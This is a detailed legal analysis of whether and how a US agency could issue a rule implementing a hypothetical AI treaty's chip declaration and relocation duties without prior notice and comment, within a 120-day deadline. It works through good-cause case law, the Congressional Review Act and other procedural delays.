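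The 2025 memorandum concerns repeals, so it would not support a new duty to declare and move chips. A similar order for the treaty would not establish good cause either, because courts decide whether it exists. But a later president who disliked the treaty might use the 2025 memorandum to try to repeal the consolidation rule without public comment.

### The written finding and the standard of review

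Because the finding and its reasons must appear in the rule, an agency cannot fix a poor explanation after someone sues. Under the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery* decisions from the 1940s, courts judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave at the time. In the truck engine case, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in its rule that skipping comment posed no risk to the public interest. Brown wrote that this reversed the test, because the agency had to show that holding a comment period would cause harm. EPA's lawyers stated the test correctly in their brief, but the court would not consider any argument missing from the rule.

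Courts have disagreed about how much to defer to an agency's finding of good cause. The Sixth Circuit gave no deference in *United States v. Cain* (2009), while in *United States v. Johnson* (2011) the Fifth Circuit asked only whether the finding was arbitrary. The D.C. Circuit left the question open in *Mack Trucks* and took a middle course two years later in *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. Brown (2014) wrote in that case that judges decide for themselves whether the facts amount to good cause, but defer to the agency's factual findings and expert judgments unless those are arbitrary.

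The Congressional Research Service thinks that *Loper Bright* probably settles the dispute in favour of this mixed approach, because the Supreme Court separated questions of law from questions of fact and policy in much the same way. The Service also doubts that the disagreement has changed many outcomes, since nearly all courts read the exception narrowly. An agency gets more deference when it makes specific factual claims. A judge would hesitate to reject a reasoned estimate that moving the chips will take 75 days, but need not defer to a bare statement that there is an emergency.

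### Cases in which courts accepted urgency

In January 2003, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) published rules on pilots without taking public comment. If the TSA notified the FAA that a pilot was a security threat, the FAA had to suspend the pilot's certificate automatically. Two Saudi pilots who lost their certificates sued, arguing that there was no urgency because the FAA could already revoke a certificate at any time.

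In *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004), Judge Rogers answered that the FAA could already suspend pilots but didn't have to, whereas the new rules required it to. The agencies had found that a comment period could delay action against dangerous pilots, and that the rules were needed to prevent "a possible imminent hazard to aircraft, persons, and property". Rogers accepted this because the agencies had a legitimate concern about further attacks after 11 September 2001, and cited a sworn declaration by the TSA's deputy administrator.

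That was not much evidence, and Rogers did not ask why the agencies had waited more than 16 months after the attacks. Congress had since passed a law requiring the same automatic suspensions, so the pilots would have gained nothing from winning. *Jifry* shows that a court may accept a prediction about a security threat without proof of its timing, but an agency would be unwise to expect the same treatment for a danger that judges know less about than hijacked aircraft.

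The Supreme Court accepted a more detailed finding in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). In November 2021 the Secretary of Health and Human Services issued an interim final rule requiring health facilities that took federal Medicare or Medicaid money to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report Biden v. Missouri, 21A240*, the secretary found that at some facilities 35% or more of staff were unvaccinated, that infected staff could pass the virus to especially vulnerable patients, and that some patients were avoiding care out of fear. The Delta variant was spreading and winter was coming, so further delay would endanger patients.

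Five justices agreed that the approaching winter flu season gave the secretary good cause. They let the rule take effect while the lawsuits continued, and did not think the two months spent preparing it undermined the claim of urgency. Justice Alito, writing for the four dissenters, objected that vaccines had been widely available for ten months and that the government had offered only a "generalized justification" for making millions of people choose between their jobs and an irreversible treatment before hearing from them. Chip owners could make a similar complaint about having to dismantle a working cluster, though that could be reversed by returning their servers.

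Courts in older cases also based their decisions on specific recent events. In *Hawaii Helicopter Operators Association v. FAA* (1995), the Ninth Circuit let the FAA impose safety rules without prior public comment after seven fatal helicopter accidents in nine months.

### Cases in which courts refused

The urgency in *Mack Trucks* came from one company's business decision. In 2001, EPA gave makers of heavy diesel engines until 2010 to cut their nitrogen oxide emissions by 95%. Most manufacturers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a technology that worked. Navistar chose a different technology, which didn't work, and kept selling engines by using emission credits it had saved. It told EPA in October 2011 that the credits would run out during the next year. EPA thought they might last only three or four months, and in January 2012 it issued an interim rule that let Navistar sell its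 engines for a penalty of $1,919 per engine.

EPA cited the harm to Navistar and its workers, customers and suppliers. Brown found no threat to safety, the environment or national security, and noted that any company facing a rule it could not meet might claim the same harm. The emergency also had not come when predicted, since Navistar was still using credits seven months after its warning. EPA also relied on the rule's short duration, but the court held that an interim rule needs good cause just as a permanent one does. Otherwise agencies could avoid comment by calling a rule temporary.

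Public comment made a difference when EPA replaced the rule three months after the court's decision. The new rule, issued with notice and comment, set higher penalties, as the D.C. Circuit (2013) recounted in a later case.

In *Sorenson*, the FCC had a more plausible emergency but did not prove it. It ran a fund that paid for captioned telephone calls for people with hearing loss. Sorenson gave its captioned telephones away, and payments from the fund rose sharply. In January 2013 the FCC restricted free phones without taking comments, because "there could be insufficient funds available". According to one commissioner's partial dissent, the fund had collected $128 million for the year, had paid out $70 million in six months, and might owe another $108 million to $159 million by the end of it.

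The court did not rule out that a financial emergency could justify skipping comment, but it found that the FCC had not shown one. "Cause for concern? Perhaps. But hardly a crisis," Brown wrote. The FCC had not established when the money would run out, or whether that would happen before a comment period could end. It also had not explained why it could not borrow money or temporarily raise contributions. An agency writing the consolidation rule would likewise have to show when the harm from chips would occur, whether it would come before a comment period could end, and why other measures could not prevent it in the meantime.

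An agency can also undermine a safety argument with its own data, as happened in the D.C. Circuit's *Jorge Lujan v. FMCSA* (2025). That September, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration issued an interim final rule that barred states from giving commercial driver's licences to most "non-domiciled" drivers, who live in the United States but have their legal home abroad. The agency argued that states could not check these drivers' foreign records. In November, two of three judges suspended the rule while the case continued.

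The agency had admitted that it lacked sufficient evidence of a measurable link between a driver's home country and safety. Its figures suggested that non-domiciled drivers held about 5% of commercial licences but accounted for about 0.2% of fatal crashes. It also expected less experienced drivers to replace them. The majority concluded that the agency had probably failed to show good cause, and that its explanation of the rule was probably arbitrary for similar reasons. The agency had also failed to consult the states first, which a separate statute required.

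Judge Karen Henderson would have accepted a different argument, the agency's prediction that advance notice would bring a surge of applications from drivers who were about to become ineligible. The agency had evidence of an earlier surge. After it announced new training requirements in June 2021, the number of licences issued rose steadily and nearly doubled in the month before the deadline. The majority's short order did not discuss this. But a rush to get licences is harmful only if the people getting them are dangerous, so doubts about the safety evidence would weaken the surge argument too. The ruling was provisional, but it suggests that an agency issuing chip consolidation rules without prior comment would have to show both that owners would hide chips and that hidden chips would do harm.

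In a more recent case, EPA issued an interim rule in July 2025 that gave steel mills until April 2027 to meet several pollution standards. It claimed good cause because some deadlines were imminent and the mills could not comply. Environmental groups sued, but EPA took comments and issued a final rule in December that confirmed the new dates. In July 2026, the court upheld those dates in *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (FindLaw). It dismissed the good cause dispute as moot because the interim rule had already been replaced and cancelling it would have achieved nothing. The decision is therefore not a precedent for treating an approaching deadline as good cause.

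### Danger from unmonitored chips

The most direct argument for good cause for the consolidation rule would be that someone could use unmonitored chips to build a dangerous AI system during the comment period. Courts are most sympathetic to threats to life, but they expect the agency to identify a particular harm. In *United States v. Reynolds* (2013), a case about registering sex offenders, the Third Circuit held that an agency could not rely on the general public safety purpose of the statute it was carrying out. By the same reasoning, stating that the treaty exists because advanced AI is dangerous would not be enough.

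The agency would also have to explain why the danger required action within weeks. American companies and universities have owned AI chips for years without monitoring, and a judge would ask what had changed. A good answer might be an intelligence report about a planned training run, or a serious incident involving a system trained on a small cluster. The agency could also estimate how quickly an owner could complete a training run that the treaty prohibits. If the run would take eight weeks, the harm could occur during two months of ordinary procedure. If it would take two years, the danger would not justify skipping the comment period, even though it would justify the treaty.

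Some of this evidence would probably be secret. In *Jifry*, Rogers read classified intelligence privately before upholding the finding that the two pilots were security threats. Rogers used it to review their individual cases, not to decide whether there was good cause for the rules, but relied on a court's general power to examine classified material. The agency could put a public summary in the rule and give the full assessment only to the judge. A summary with no dates or reasons would look like the assertion that failed in *Sorenson*.

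The rule's low threshold makes this argument harder to make. A site with 100,000 chips could plausibly be dangerous within weeks, but the rule would also cover a university with 24 chips. If the agency's assessment discussed only large clusters, the university could use it against the agency, as the truck drivers used the crash figures. The government might reply that many small clusters can work together, or that other countries will not give up their chips while Americans keep undeclared ones. It would need evidence for either claim.

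### Advance notice and the risk of evasion

The argument about evasion is strongest for small clusters because they are much easier to hide, but the argument about danger is weakest for them. An owner of 24 chips who had read the proposal could defeat the rule by splitting them up, selling them or shipping them abroad before it took effect.

Courts accepted this reasoning in the price-control cases of the 1970s and early 1980s. A special court, the Temporary Emergency Court of Appeals, agreed that if the government announced a future increase in the permitted price of crude oil, producers might hold back oil until they could charge more. It also agreed that advance news of a price freeze could cause a "massive rush to raise prices". The court relied on the government's reasonable prediction of how sellers would behave, according to the Congressional Research Service.

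Judges have been more skeptical of agencies' predictions outside price control. In *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Co. v. FERC* (1992), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission said that developers would hurry to start environmentally damaging projects if it announced stricter requirements in advance. The D.C. Circuit answered that companies plan construction long ahead, while sellers can change prices quickly. The commission had no evidence that developers would, or even could, speed up their projects.

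Moving a small chip cluster before a rule takes effect is more like raising a price than building a pipeline. An owner can unplug an eight-chip server and put it in a van the same day. A data centre with 10,000 chips depends on its building, power supply and cooling, so its owner could not move it out of sight during a 30-day comment period. The agency should therefore make the evasion argument about small and medium-sized clusters and admit that it does not apply to the largest.

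The government must prove that owners both could and would act on the warning. The Ninth Circuit refused to assume that people would act on advance notice in the two *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant* decisions of 2018 and 2021. The Department of Homeland Security had changed asylum rules without prior comment, and argued that advance notice would have caused a surge in border crossings before the change took effect. The court found too little evidence of that. It reasoned that announcing a rule will "likely often, or even always" cause some temporary increase in the conduct the agency wants to restrict. If such an increase were good cause, agencies could nearly always skip comment.

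A federal district court in Washington agreed in *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. Trump* (2020), another asylum case. Both courts required the government to prove that the particular announcement at issue would cause serious harm. Neither ruled out that a surge could justify immediate action.

For proof, the agency could compare sales of used servers before and after the treaty's signature, and ask customs officers whether they had stopped more undeclared shipments. Records showing that companies moved chips in the weeks between the announcement of earlier export controls and their effective date would also help. Henderson found the 2021 rise in truck licences persuasive because similar people had responded to a similar deadline. A survey asking chip owners what they might do would be much weaker evidence.

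Chip owners would have a good reply, because the treaty would already have warned them. The 16-chip threshold and the 120-day deadline would have been public since signature at the latest, and Congress would have debated an implementing act, so anyone determined to hide a cluster could start before the agency proposed a rule. The agency would have to show that a proposal would add information useful for evasion, such as how inspectors would identify networked chips. Alternatively, it could argue that the harm came from delay. If moving chips remained lawful until the rule took effect, each week of comment would give owners another week to disperse them.

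The second answer raises the question on which the FCC lost, which is whether the agency had alternatives. If the implementing act allowed it, the agency could immediately ban transfers and order owners to keep records, then take comments on the rest of the rule. It could also apply the threshold to what each owner held on the day of signature, so that nobody gained by splitting up a cluster later. Neither measure would find chips that an owner had already hidden or exported, and a transfer ban is hard to enforce without a register of who owns what. The agency therefore has a decent case for requiring declarations at once. Its case for imposing the relocation duty at once is weaker, because an owner who has declared a cluster and may not move it has little opportunity to evade the rule.

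### The treaty deadline

The deadline would be the easiest fact to prove but probably the least persuasive on its own. In *Asiana Airlines*, the D.C. Circuit held that a strict statutory deadline does not by itself amount to good cause. Congress can waive the APA in the statute that sets the deadline.

A deadline can still help show good cause when combined with other facts. In *Petry v. Block* (1984), a 1981 budget law required the Agriculture Department's Food and Nutrition Service to write several complicated rules within a limited period, and the agency had only three full-time employees for the work. The D.C. Circuit held that these facts together established good cause, although neither the deadlines nor the staff shortage would have been enough alone. The court took a similar view of a tight deadline and a complex statute in *Methodist Hospital of Sacramento v. Shalala* (1994), but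 in *Asiana* it described the *Methodist Hospital* discussion as unnecessary to that case's result.

A treaty deadline could help the government more than a statutory one, because Congress can extend a deadline it set but cannot change a treaty date alone. Missing a treaty deadline could also put the United States in breach. But the treaty deadline applies to the United States as a whole, not to the agency in particular. The agency's position would be clearer if the implementing act repeated the 120-day limit, because carrying out the duty on time would then be one of the agency's own functions.

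The agency would also have to work backwards from day 120 to show when the rule had to bind, as it would to justify the 30-day deadline for declarations. Saying only that 120 days is short would prove little, since a 30-day comment period fits within it. If the rule had to bind by day 15, no ordinary comment period that began at entry into force could finish in time. If it could wait until day 50, a judge would expect the agency to take comments.

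### A deadline the government chose

The best objection is that the government created the emergency itself, because American negotiators agreed to the 120-day deadline. If the treaty entered into force six months after signature, the agency could have published a proposal in the first month and finished the rule before the 120 days began, much as the Commerce Department did with its nuclear inspection rule.

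Courts generally expect an agency that claims an emergency to act quickly, and not to create or worsen the problem through its own delay. In *San Diego Air Sports Center v. FAA* (1989), the Ninth Circuit rejected a good-cause claim from an agency that had waited two years. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Homeland Security* (2020), a federal court in California cited other cases in which delays of six to eight months had undermined the claim. The D.C. Circuit has been more willing to accept good cause when the pressure came from outside the agency. It did so in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Block* (1981), where an unexpected court ruling threatened to disrupt the poultry industry, and in a 1982 case about the finances of federal employees' health insurance.

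The government could argue that the treaty deadline also came from outside, because other countries insisted on it. That would be convincing if the parties had negotiated during a crisis and brought the treaty into force at once, but much less so if American officials had proposed the 120-day deadline. A judge would be unlikely to let the agency blame the negotiators, since both work for the president.

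The agency could also argue that it had no power to act earlier. A proposal must cite legal authority, and there might be none until Congress passed the implementing act. If the act became law a week before entry into force, the agency would have had only that week to propose a rule and take comments. But it could have published a draft when the agreement was signed and asked for comments informally. That would not have satisfied section 553, though it would have shown that the agency used the time it had.

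The agency might also say that it deliberately stayed silent because a proposal would have prompted owners to start hiding chips. This is consistent with the evasion argument and has the same weakness, since the signed treaty had already given them reason to do so.

Much would therefore depend on the date from which a judge measured the delay. In *Biden v. Missouri*, the majority considered the two months that the agency spent preparing its rule, while Alito counted from when vaccines became available. For a chip rule, the government would count from the implementing act and a challenger from the treaty's signature. A gap of two months or less between signature and the rule would probably not defeat a well-supported good-cause finding. After six months without a proposal, the finding would probably fail, unless something unexpected had happened late in that period. If the gap fell between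 two and six months, the case could turn on how the agency had used the time.

### Drafting the finding

The statute asks for only a "brief statement of reasons", but a one-paragraph finding would be a mistake for a rule this disruptive. The agency should include:

- the ground it relies on for each main part of the rule, with the reasons for each;
- the harm it expects during a comment period, with an estimate of when it would happen;
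- a calculation showing why comments could not end in time;
- evidence that owners would react to advance notice and could do so within weeks;
- an account of what the agency did after signature, and when it received authority to issue the rule;
- the alternatives it considered, including a shorter comment period and a temporary ban on transfers;
- the dates for later comments and for any changes to the rule.

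If the rule is to bind on publication, the agency also needs to find good cause for waiving the separate 30-day delay.

A weak finding might read like this:

> The Department finds good cause to issue this rule without prior notice and comment. Unmonitored AI chips pose a grave risk to national security, and the treaty requires action within 120 days. Advance notice could lead some owners to evade the rule. Delay would therefore be impracticable and contrary to the public interest. Because this is an interim rule, the public may comment after it takes effect.

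Every sentence may be true, but a challenger would have an answer to each reason. The department does not identify any harm that would occur before the comment period ended. It relies on the deadline without explaining how it would spend the 120 days. Its claim that notice "could" lead to evasion resembles the FCC's claim that there "could" be too little money, and the department could say the same of almost any restriction. The department's last sentence fails under *Mack Trucks*.

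In a stronger hypothetical version, the parties sign the treaty on 1 March, the implementing act becomes law on 28 March, and the treaty enters into force on 1 April.

> The Department finds that notice and comment before this rule takes effect are impracticable and contrary to the public interest. The United States must consolidate covered chip clusters by 30 July. We surveyed 40 receiving facilities and found that the moves will take 75 days, including notice to the treaty body. Owners must therefore declare their chips by 16 May, and they need 30 days to prepare, so the rule must take effect by 16 April. Our negotiators asked for six months between signature and entry into force, but the other parties refused. We began drafting on 2 March and received authority to issue the rule on 28 March. A 30-day comment period beginning that day would have ended on 27 April. We considered a 15-day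 period, which would have left four days to review comments and revise the rule. We also considered only banning transfers, but that would not have produced the declarations we need. Until this rule takes effect, owners may lawfully disperse their chips, and they can move an eight-chip server in a day. Dealers resold 2,300 such servers in March, compared with a monthly average of 400 last year, and customs officers stopped 11 undeclared shipments. The Department of Energy estimates that the owner of a hidden cluster of 500 chips could complete a prohibited training run in eight weeks. The docket contains these data and a public version of the estimate. We are proposing a list of receiving facilities separately today, with comments due by 1 May. We will accept comments on this rule until 16 May and publish any changes by 1 June.

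This finding gives a judge facts to defer to, and it addresses the questions that the FCC left unanswered in *Sorenson*. The department has also limited what it does without public comment and left time to correct mistakes before most servers move.

A challenger could still attack the department's case for good cause. The jump in sales began after signature, which suggests that owners were responding to the treaty and would have learned little from a proposed rule. The department could reply that those sales would have stayed lawful throughout a comment period. Its case also depends on the 75-day estimate for the moves. If they took only 45 days, the rule could have waited until 16 May and the department could have taken public comment first. The Energy Department's estimate concerns clusters of 500 chips, so the owner of 24 chips would have the best chance of persuading a court that the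 emergency did not extend to a cluster that small.

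## Setting the effective date and meeting a 120-day deadline

Even if an agency can lawfully skip public comment, other laws can still delay its rule for weeks, and different officials control those delays. The longest fixed wait, 60 days for a major rule, would use up half of the treaty's 120 days.

| Requirement | Usual delay | What lifts or shortens it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay after publication, 5 U.S.C. 553(d) | 30 days | Foreign affairs exemption, or a separate good cause finding | The agency, subject to court review |
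| Congressional Review Act | 60 days for a major rule | Good cause finding under section 808(2), or an executive order under section 801(c) | The agency or the president |
| White House review | Up to 90 days | Foreign affairs carve-out, or emergency handling | White House budget office |
| Regulatory Flexibility Act | Time to write an analysis | No duty to propose the rule, or an emergency finding | The agency |
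| Paperwork Reduction Act | At least 90 days for a new form | Emergency approval for up to 180 days | White House budget office |
| Publication | Days or weeks | Emergency schedule, or actual notice to the people bound | Office of the Federal Register, or the agency |

### The 30-day delay

The foreign affairs exemption also lifts the required delay before a rule takes effect. Good cause for skipping the delay is a separate question from good cause for skipping public comment, because the delay is meant to give people time to prepare. The Congressional Research Service explains that the D.C. Circuit weighs the need for immediate action against fairness to the people affected.

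An agency can have good cause to skip the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect but not to skip public comment. In *Riverbend Farms v. Madigan* (1992), the Ninth Circuit considered weekly limits on sales of navel oranges. The Agriculture Department could not give 30 days' notice of each limit because the committee advising it revised its forecasts until the week began. But the department could have announced the committee's meetings and taken comments every week, so it lacked good cause to skip comment.

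The consolidation rule should be fair to owners if it takes effect on publication but gives them 30 days to declare their chips and longer to move them. BIS did something similar with the AI Diffusion Rule, which took effect four months before most companies had to comply. Only the ban on splitting, hiding or transferring clusters would apply from the first day, and owners need little time to prepare to leave their servers in place.

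### The 60-day delay for major rules

Congress passed the Congressional Review Act (CRA) in 1996 so that it could reject a rule before people spent money complying with it. A major rule cannot take effect until 60 days after it is published or both houses receive it, whichever is later. A rule is major if it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, to raise an industry's costs sharply, or to do significant harm to competition, investment or innovation. The head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the White House budget office that reviews regulations, decides whether a rule is major. The consolidation rule would almost certainly qualify. At 2025 prices, 200 clusters at the threshold would contain about $100 million of chips, and the rule would also cover every large data centre.

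Under section 808(2), the agency can waive the wait if it finds good cause, in the same words that the APA uses for skipping comment. Nickles, Reid and Stevens (1996), three senators behind the act, explained in *Congressional Review Title of H.R. 3136* that the waiver covers only rules exempt from comment under the good cause exception "or an analogous statute". So if the agency cited only the foreign affairs exemption, a rule published on day one might not bind anyone until day 60.

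The agency could argue that the senators read the waiver too narrowly. They put their statement in the record three weeks after the president signed the law, and section 808(2) covers "any rule" for which an agency makes the finding. The budget office's 1999 guidance, quoted in Copeland's *Errors and Inconsistencies in GAO's Reports on the Congressional Review Act* (2018), also left other circumstances to be decided case by case. But the agency would be safer including a good cause finding even in a rule that should qualify for the foreign-affairs exemption.

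A good-cause finding must follow the statute's wording. In *Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 462 major rules from the Biden administration. In six, agencies tried to claim good cause but did not find that notice and public procedure were impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In all, 119 rules had effective dates earlier than the statutory delay allowed. GAO notes that this delay generally overrides the date an agency prints in the rule.

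It is less clear whether a chip owner could use this in court. Section 805 bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the act, and several courts have refused to hear complaints that an agency ignored the CRA. But Nickles and colleagues expected that a court could recognise that a rule was not yet in effect, and an owner fined for transferring chips on day 20 would argue exactly that.

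The good cause waiver also seems to be unavailable to an agency that takes comments first. GAO's general counsel told Congress in 1997 that the waiver applied only to rules issued without notice and comment. GAO took a different view in 2018, which Copeland, a former GAO employee, criticised as contrary to the act's text. On the 1997 reading, an agency that held a 15-day comment period would lose 75 days, 15 to the comment period and 60 to the wait it could no longer waive.

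The president can lift the 60-day wait under section 801(c). To do so, the president must notify Congress and determine by executive order that the rule is necessary because of an emergency, for national security or to enforce criminal laws, or that it was issued under a statute implementing a trade agreement. An AI treaty is not a trade agreement, but the national security ground would apply, whether or not the agency took comments. The order would not lift the APA's 30-day delay.

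Exempting the rule from section 553 would not remove the CRA's wait either, nor would ECRA's exclusion. Congress wrote the CRA to apply notwithstanding other laws, and Nickles and colleagues warned against inferring exemptions. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that even the press release in which BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule was a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress. An act implementing the treaty should therefore expressly exempt the rule from section 801(a)(3) as well as section 553. If the agency used the Defense Production Act, its finding of "urgent and compelling circumstances" could reasonably be said to come from an analogous statute.

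Delivery to Congress can add time. Both houses require paper copies, and agencies cannot predict exactly when each house will record a rule as received. The Department of Energy often sets effective dates 75 days after publication to allow for this. A rule with a valid good cause waiver can take effect before delivery, but a rule that relies on the president's waiver cannot. For emergencies, the senators suggested notifying Congress at the same time as the public, by fax if necessary.

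Neither waiver stops Congress from overturning the rule. GAO counted 42 rules that Congress had overturned under the CRA by April 2026. A disapproval resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so it is unlikely while the president who joined the treaty is in office. But if one became law, the agency could not reissue the rule in substantially the same form without a new law. Since the treaty fixes the rule's main terms, the agency would have little room to write a different one.

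### White House review

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to send significant regulations to OIRA before publishing them. OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review a draft. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 2023 order that had raised the main cost threshold to $200 million, returning it to $100 million. The following month he extended the review to independent agencies, so giving the consolidation rule to one of them, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, would not avoid it.

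The order exempts rules that pertain to a military or foreign affairs function, but not rules on importing or exporting non-defence goods. Chip export controls therefore go through review even though ECRA exempts them from the APA. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that OIRA received BIS's planned replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule on 26 February 2026.

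The carve-out more plausibly covers a rule about moving chips within the United States than a companion rule that stops owners from exporting them. In practice, OIRA would decide whether the carve-out applies. The agency would have to contact OIRA anyway, because OIRA determines whether the rule is major.

This review is still the easiest requirement to shorten. In an emergency, or when the law requires faster action, an agency only has to notify OIRA as soon as possible and follow the usual steps as far as practicable. OIRA works for the president, so a president committed to the treaty could have the review finished in days, and a chip owner cannot sue to enforce the order. Another 2025 order, which tells agencies to identify ten rules to repeal for every new one, exempts rules on foreign affairs and national security functions.

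### Small organisations and the declaration form

An agency does not have to analyse a rule's effects on small organisations under the Regulatory Flexibility Act if it makes a valid good cause finding or the foreign affairs exemption applies. If it proposes the rule for comment instead, it must publish one analysis with the proposal and another with the final rule, unless it certifies that the rule will not significantly affect a substantial number of small organisations. That would be hard to do with a threshold of 16 chips. In an emergency, the agency can skip the first analysis and delay the second for up to 180 days after publishing the final rule. If it has not finished the second analysis by then, the rule lapses.

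The declaration form raises a separate problem because the Paperwork Reduction Act has no foreign affairs exemption. The Act requires an agency to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before asking ten or more people the same questions. For a form that is not part of a proposed rule, the agency normally takes public comments for 60 days and then submits the form to OMB, which must allow at least 30 more days for comments. An agency that started on day one would get approval around day 90 at the earliest.

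If the agency went ahead without OMB approval, it could lose its power to punish owners who did not file. The Paperwork Reduction Act protects people from any penalty for ignoring a form that lacks a valid OMB control number, and they can raise this defence at any stage of a case. Courts have rejected the defence from people who failed to file tax returns, because Congress requires those returns by statute. The implementing act should therefore either impose the duty to declare in its own text or exempt the first declaration from the Paperwork Reduction Act.

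Otherwise, the agency can ask OMB for emergency approval. The permitted reasons include likely public harm and the risk of missing a "statutory or court ordered deadline". A treaty deadline is not on that list, which is another reason for Congress to repeat the 120-day limit in the implementing act. Emergency approval lasts at most 180 days. If the agency handed over the register on day 120, the first 90-day update would be due on day 210, so the agency would have to start the ordinary approval process soon after the rule took effect.

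### Publication and actual notice

A rule normally binds the public once the Office of the Federal Register makes it available for public inspection, usually one business day before it appears in print. The D.C. Circuit held in *National Council of Agricultural Employers v. DOL* (Ginsburg, 2025) that an agency can correct or withdraw the text without notice and comment before public inspection.

In that case, the Labor Department submitted a 722-page rule on farm workers' visas on 11 January 2021 and asked for emergency publication on 15 January. The office replied that it had a backlog and could not publish the rule by 19 January. President Biden took office on 20 January, and the department withdrew the rule. The agency writing the consolidation rule should keep the text short and warn the office early. To use the emergency schedule, it must explain in a letter what the emergency is and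 why the public needs immediate access.

An agency with good cause to waive the 30-day delay can bind people before publication by giving them actual notice. Ginsburg cites criminal convictions under unpublished rules, including one under a Coast Guard notice that closed the Thames River for the launch of a nuclear submarine. The agency could therefore bind the large cloud companies by sending them the transfer ban as soon as the treaty entered into force, but it could not do this with small laboratories it had yet to identify. The rule would also have to take effect on notice rather than on publication. The Labor Department tied its 2021 rule to publication, so the rule never bound anyone.

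### Choosing the form of the rule

The most common choice is the interim final rule. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) reports that BIS used this form for its three main chip export rules, partly to stop buyers from stockpiling. GAO found that agencies cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed from 2013 to January 2025. Critics often complain that "interim" rules become permanent by neglect. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites research which found that agencies never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules published since the early 1990s. The consolidation rule should therefore include a date by which the agency must respond to comments. The courts would have to decide whether a later response can cure the lack of a prior comment period.

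A temporary rule, which expires on a fixed date, would suit the treaty body's 30-day changes to the threshold, or a ban on transfers while the agency finishes the relocation rule. It is poorly suited to relocation itself, because its expiry would not return servers that had already been moved.

With a direct final rule, the agency publishes a final text and announces that it will take effect on a later date unless someone objects. If someone does, the agency withdraws the rule and starts again with an ordinary proposal. The Environmental Protection Agency popularized this form in the 1980s for routine approvals of state air-quality plans, and it would withdraw a rule after a single adverse comment.

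The Department of Energy used a direct final rule for a much more controversial subject, energy standards for cookers. Its 2023 proposal received many hostile comments. In February 2024 the department adopted many of the same standards under an energy statute that has its own procedure for direct final rules. That statute requires a joint recommendation from people who fairly represent the relevant points of view. The department must also take comments for 110 days and withdraw the rule if an adverse comment "may provide a reasonable basis" for doing so.

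More than 20 states objected on the last day for comments. The department kept the rule anyway, and several states sued. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *State of Mississippi v. Department of Energy* (Oldham, 2026). Industry and environmental groups had made the recommendation without any state, although the statute named states among the interests to be represented. Utah and Montana had also submitted engineering evidence that banning one type of power supply could make cookers less reliable. Judge Oldham held that these objections were enough to require the department to withdraw the rule. Judge Haynes agreed to send the rule back, but only for the department to reconsider.

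The decision interprets the energy statute, not the APA, so it does not make every disputed direct final rule unlawful. But the consolidation rule would fail as a direct final rule for the same practical reason. Once one owner objected to moving its servers, the agency would have to withdraw the rule or defend a plainly false claim of consensus. The agency could still use a direct final rule for small corrections, such as a new address for declarations.

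The last option is an ordinary proposal with a short comment period. A period of 15 days might be defensible in an emergency. This avoids the dispute about skipping comment, but the agency would again have to do the small-organisation analysis and, for a major rule, would probably need the president's waiver.

### The 120 days on a calendar

The calendars below use the dates from the sample good-cause finding, with the treaty signed on 1 March and in force on 1 April. Day 120 is 30 July. They also assume that:

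- Congress passed the implementing act before signature;
- comment periods last 30 days, and the agency then needs 15 days to answer comments, revise the rule and clear it with the White House;
- Congress receives each rule on the day of publication;
- OMB gives emergency approval for the declaration form;
- owners have 30 days to declare, and moves take 75 days, including notice to the treaty body.

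The first two calendars include the full 60-day wait, and the APA's 30-day wait runs within it. The other two assume that the agency or the president has lawfully waived both waits.

| Step | Proposal at entry into force | Proposal at signature | Interim final rule on day one | Split version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal published | 1 April | 1 March | None | 1 April, relocation only |
| Comments close | 1 May | 31 March | 1 May | 1 May |
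| Binding text published | 16 May | 15 April | 1 April | 1 April for declarations; 16 May for relocation |
| Rule takes effect | 15 July | 14 June | 1 April | 1 April; 16 May |
| Declarations due | 14 August | 14 July | 1 May | 1 May |
| Last chips moved | 28 October | 27 September | 15 July | 30 July |
| Result | 90 days late | 59 days late | 15 days early | On the deadline |

Allowing 15 days to turn comments into a final rule is optimistic. BIS published its proposed rule on foreign technology in connected vehicles on 26 September 2024 and the final rule on 16 January 2025, and the rule took effect on 17 March, according to GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025). It took 172 days to get from the proposal to the effective date, even though BIS had already asked for comments on the subject six months before the proposal. At the same pace, a consolidation rule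 proposed on 1 April would take effect on 20 September.

Proposing the rule at signature could work if the government lifted both the 60-day wait and the APA's 30-day wait. The rule would take effect on 15 April, declarations would arrive by 15 May, and the last chips would move on 29 July, a day before the deadline. If the president lifted the 60-day wait but the APA's 30 days still applied, the moves would finish on 28 August, missing the deadline. With a longer gap between signature and entry into force, the agency would need no waiver. It could propose the rule on 1 January, publish the final version on 15 February and have it take effect on 16 April, and the moves would finish on 30 July, the day of the deadline.

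The interim final rule leaves the most time to spare, but only if its good cause finding covers the CRA as well as the APA. If the agency relied on the foreign affairs exemption alone and nobody waived the CRA's 60-day wait, the rule would take effect on 31 May. Declarations would then be due by 30 June, and the last chips would move on 13 September, 45 days after the deadline.

### Declarations first, relocation after comment

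In the split version, the agency issues an interim final rule on 1 April that requires declarations and bans transfers. On the same day, it proposes the relocation rule, including the list of receiving facilities. Owners submit their declarations while they comment on where their servers should go, so the agency can check its relocation plans against the declared number of chips before finalizing them.

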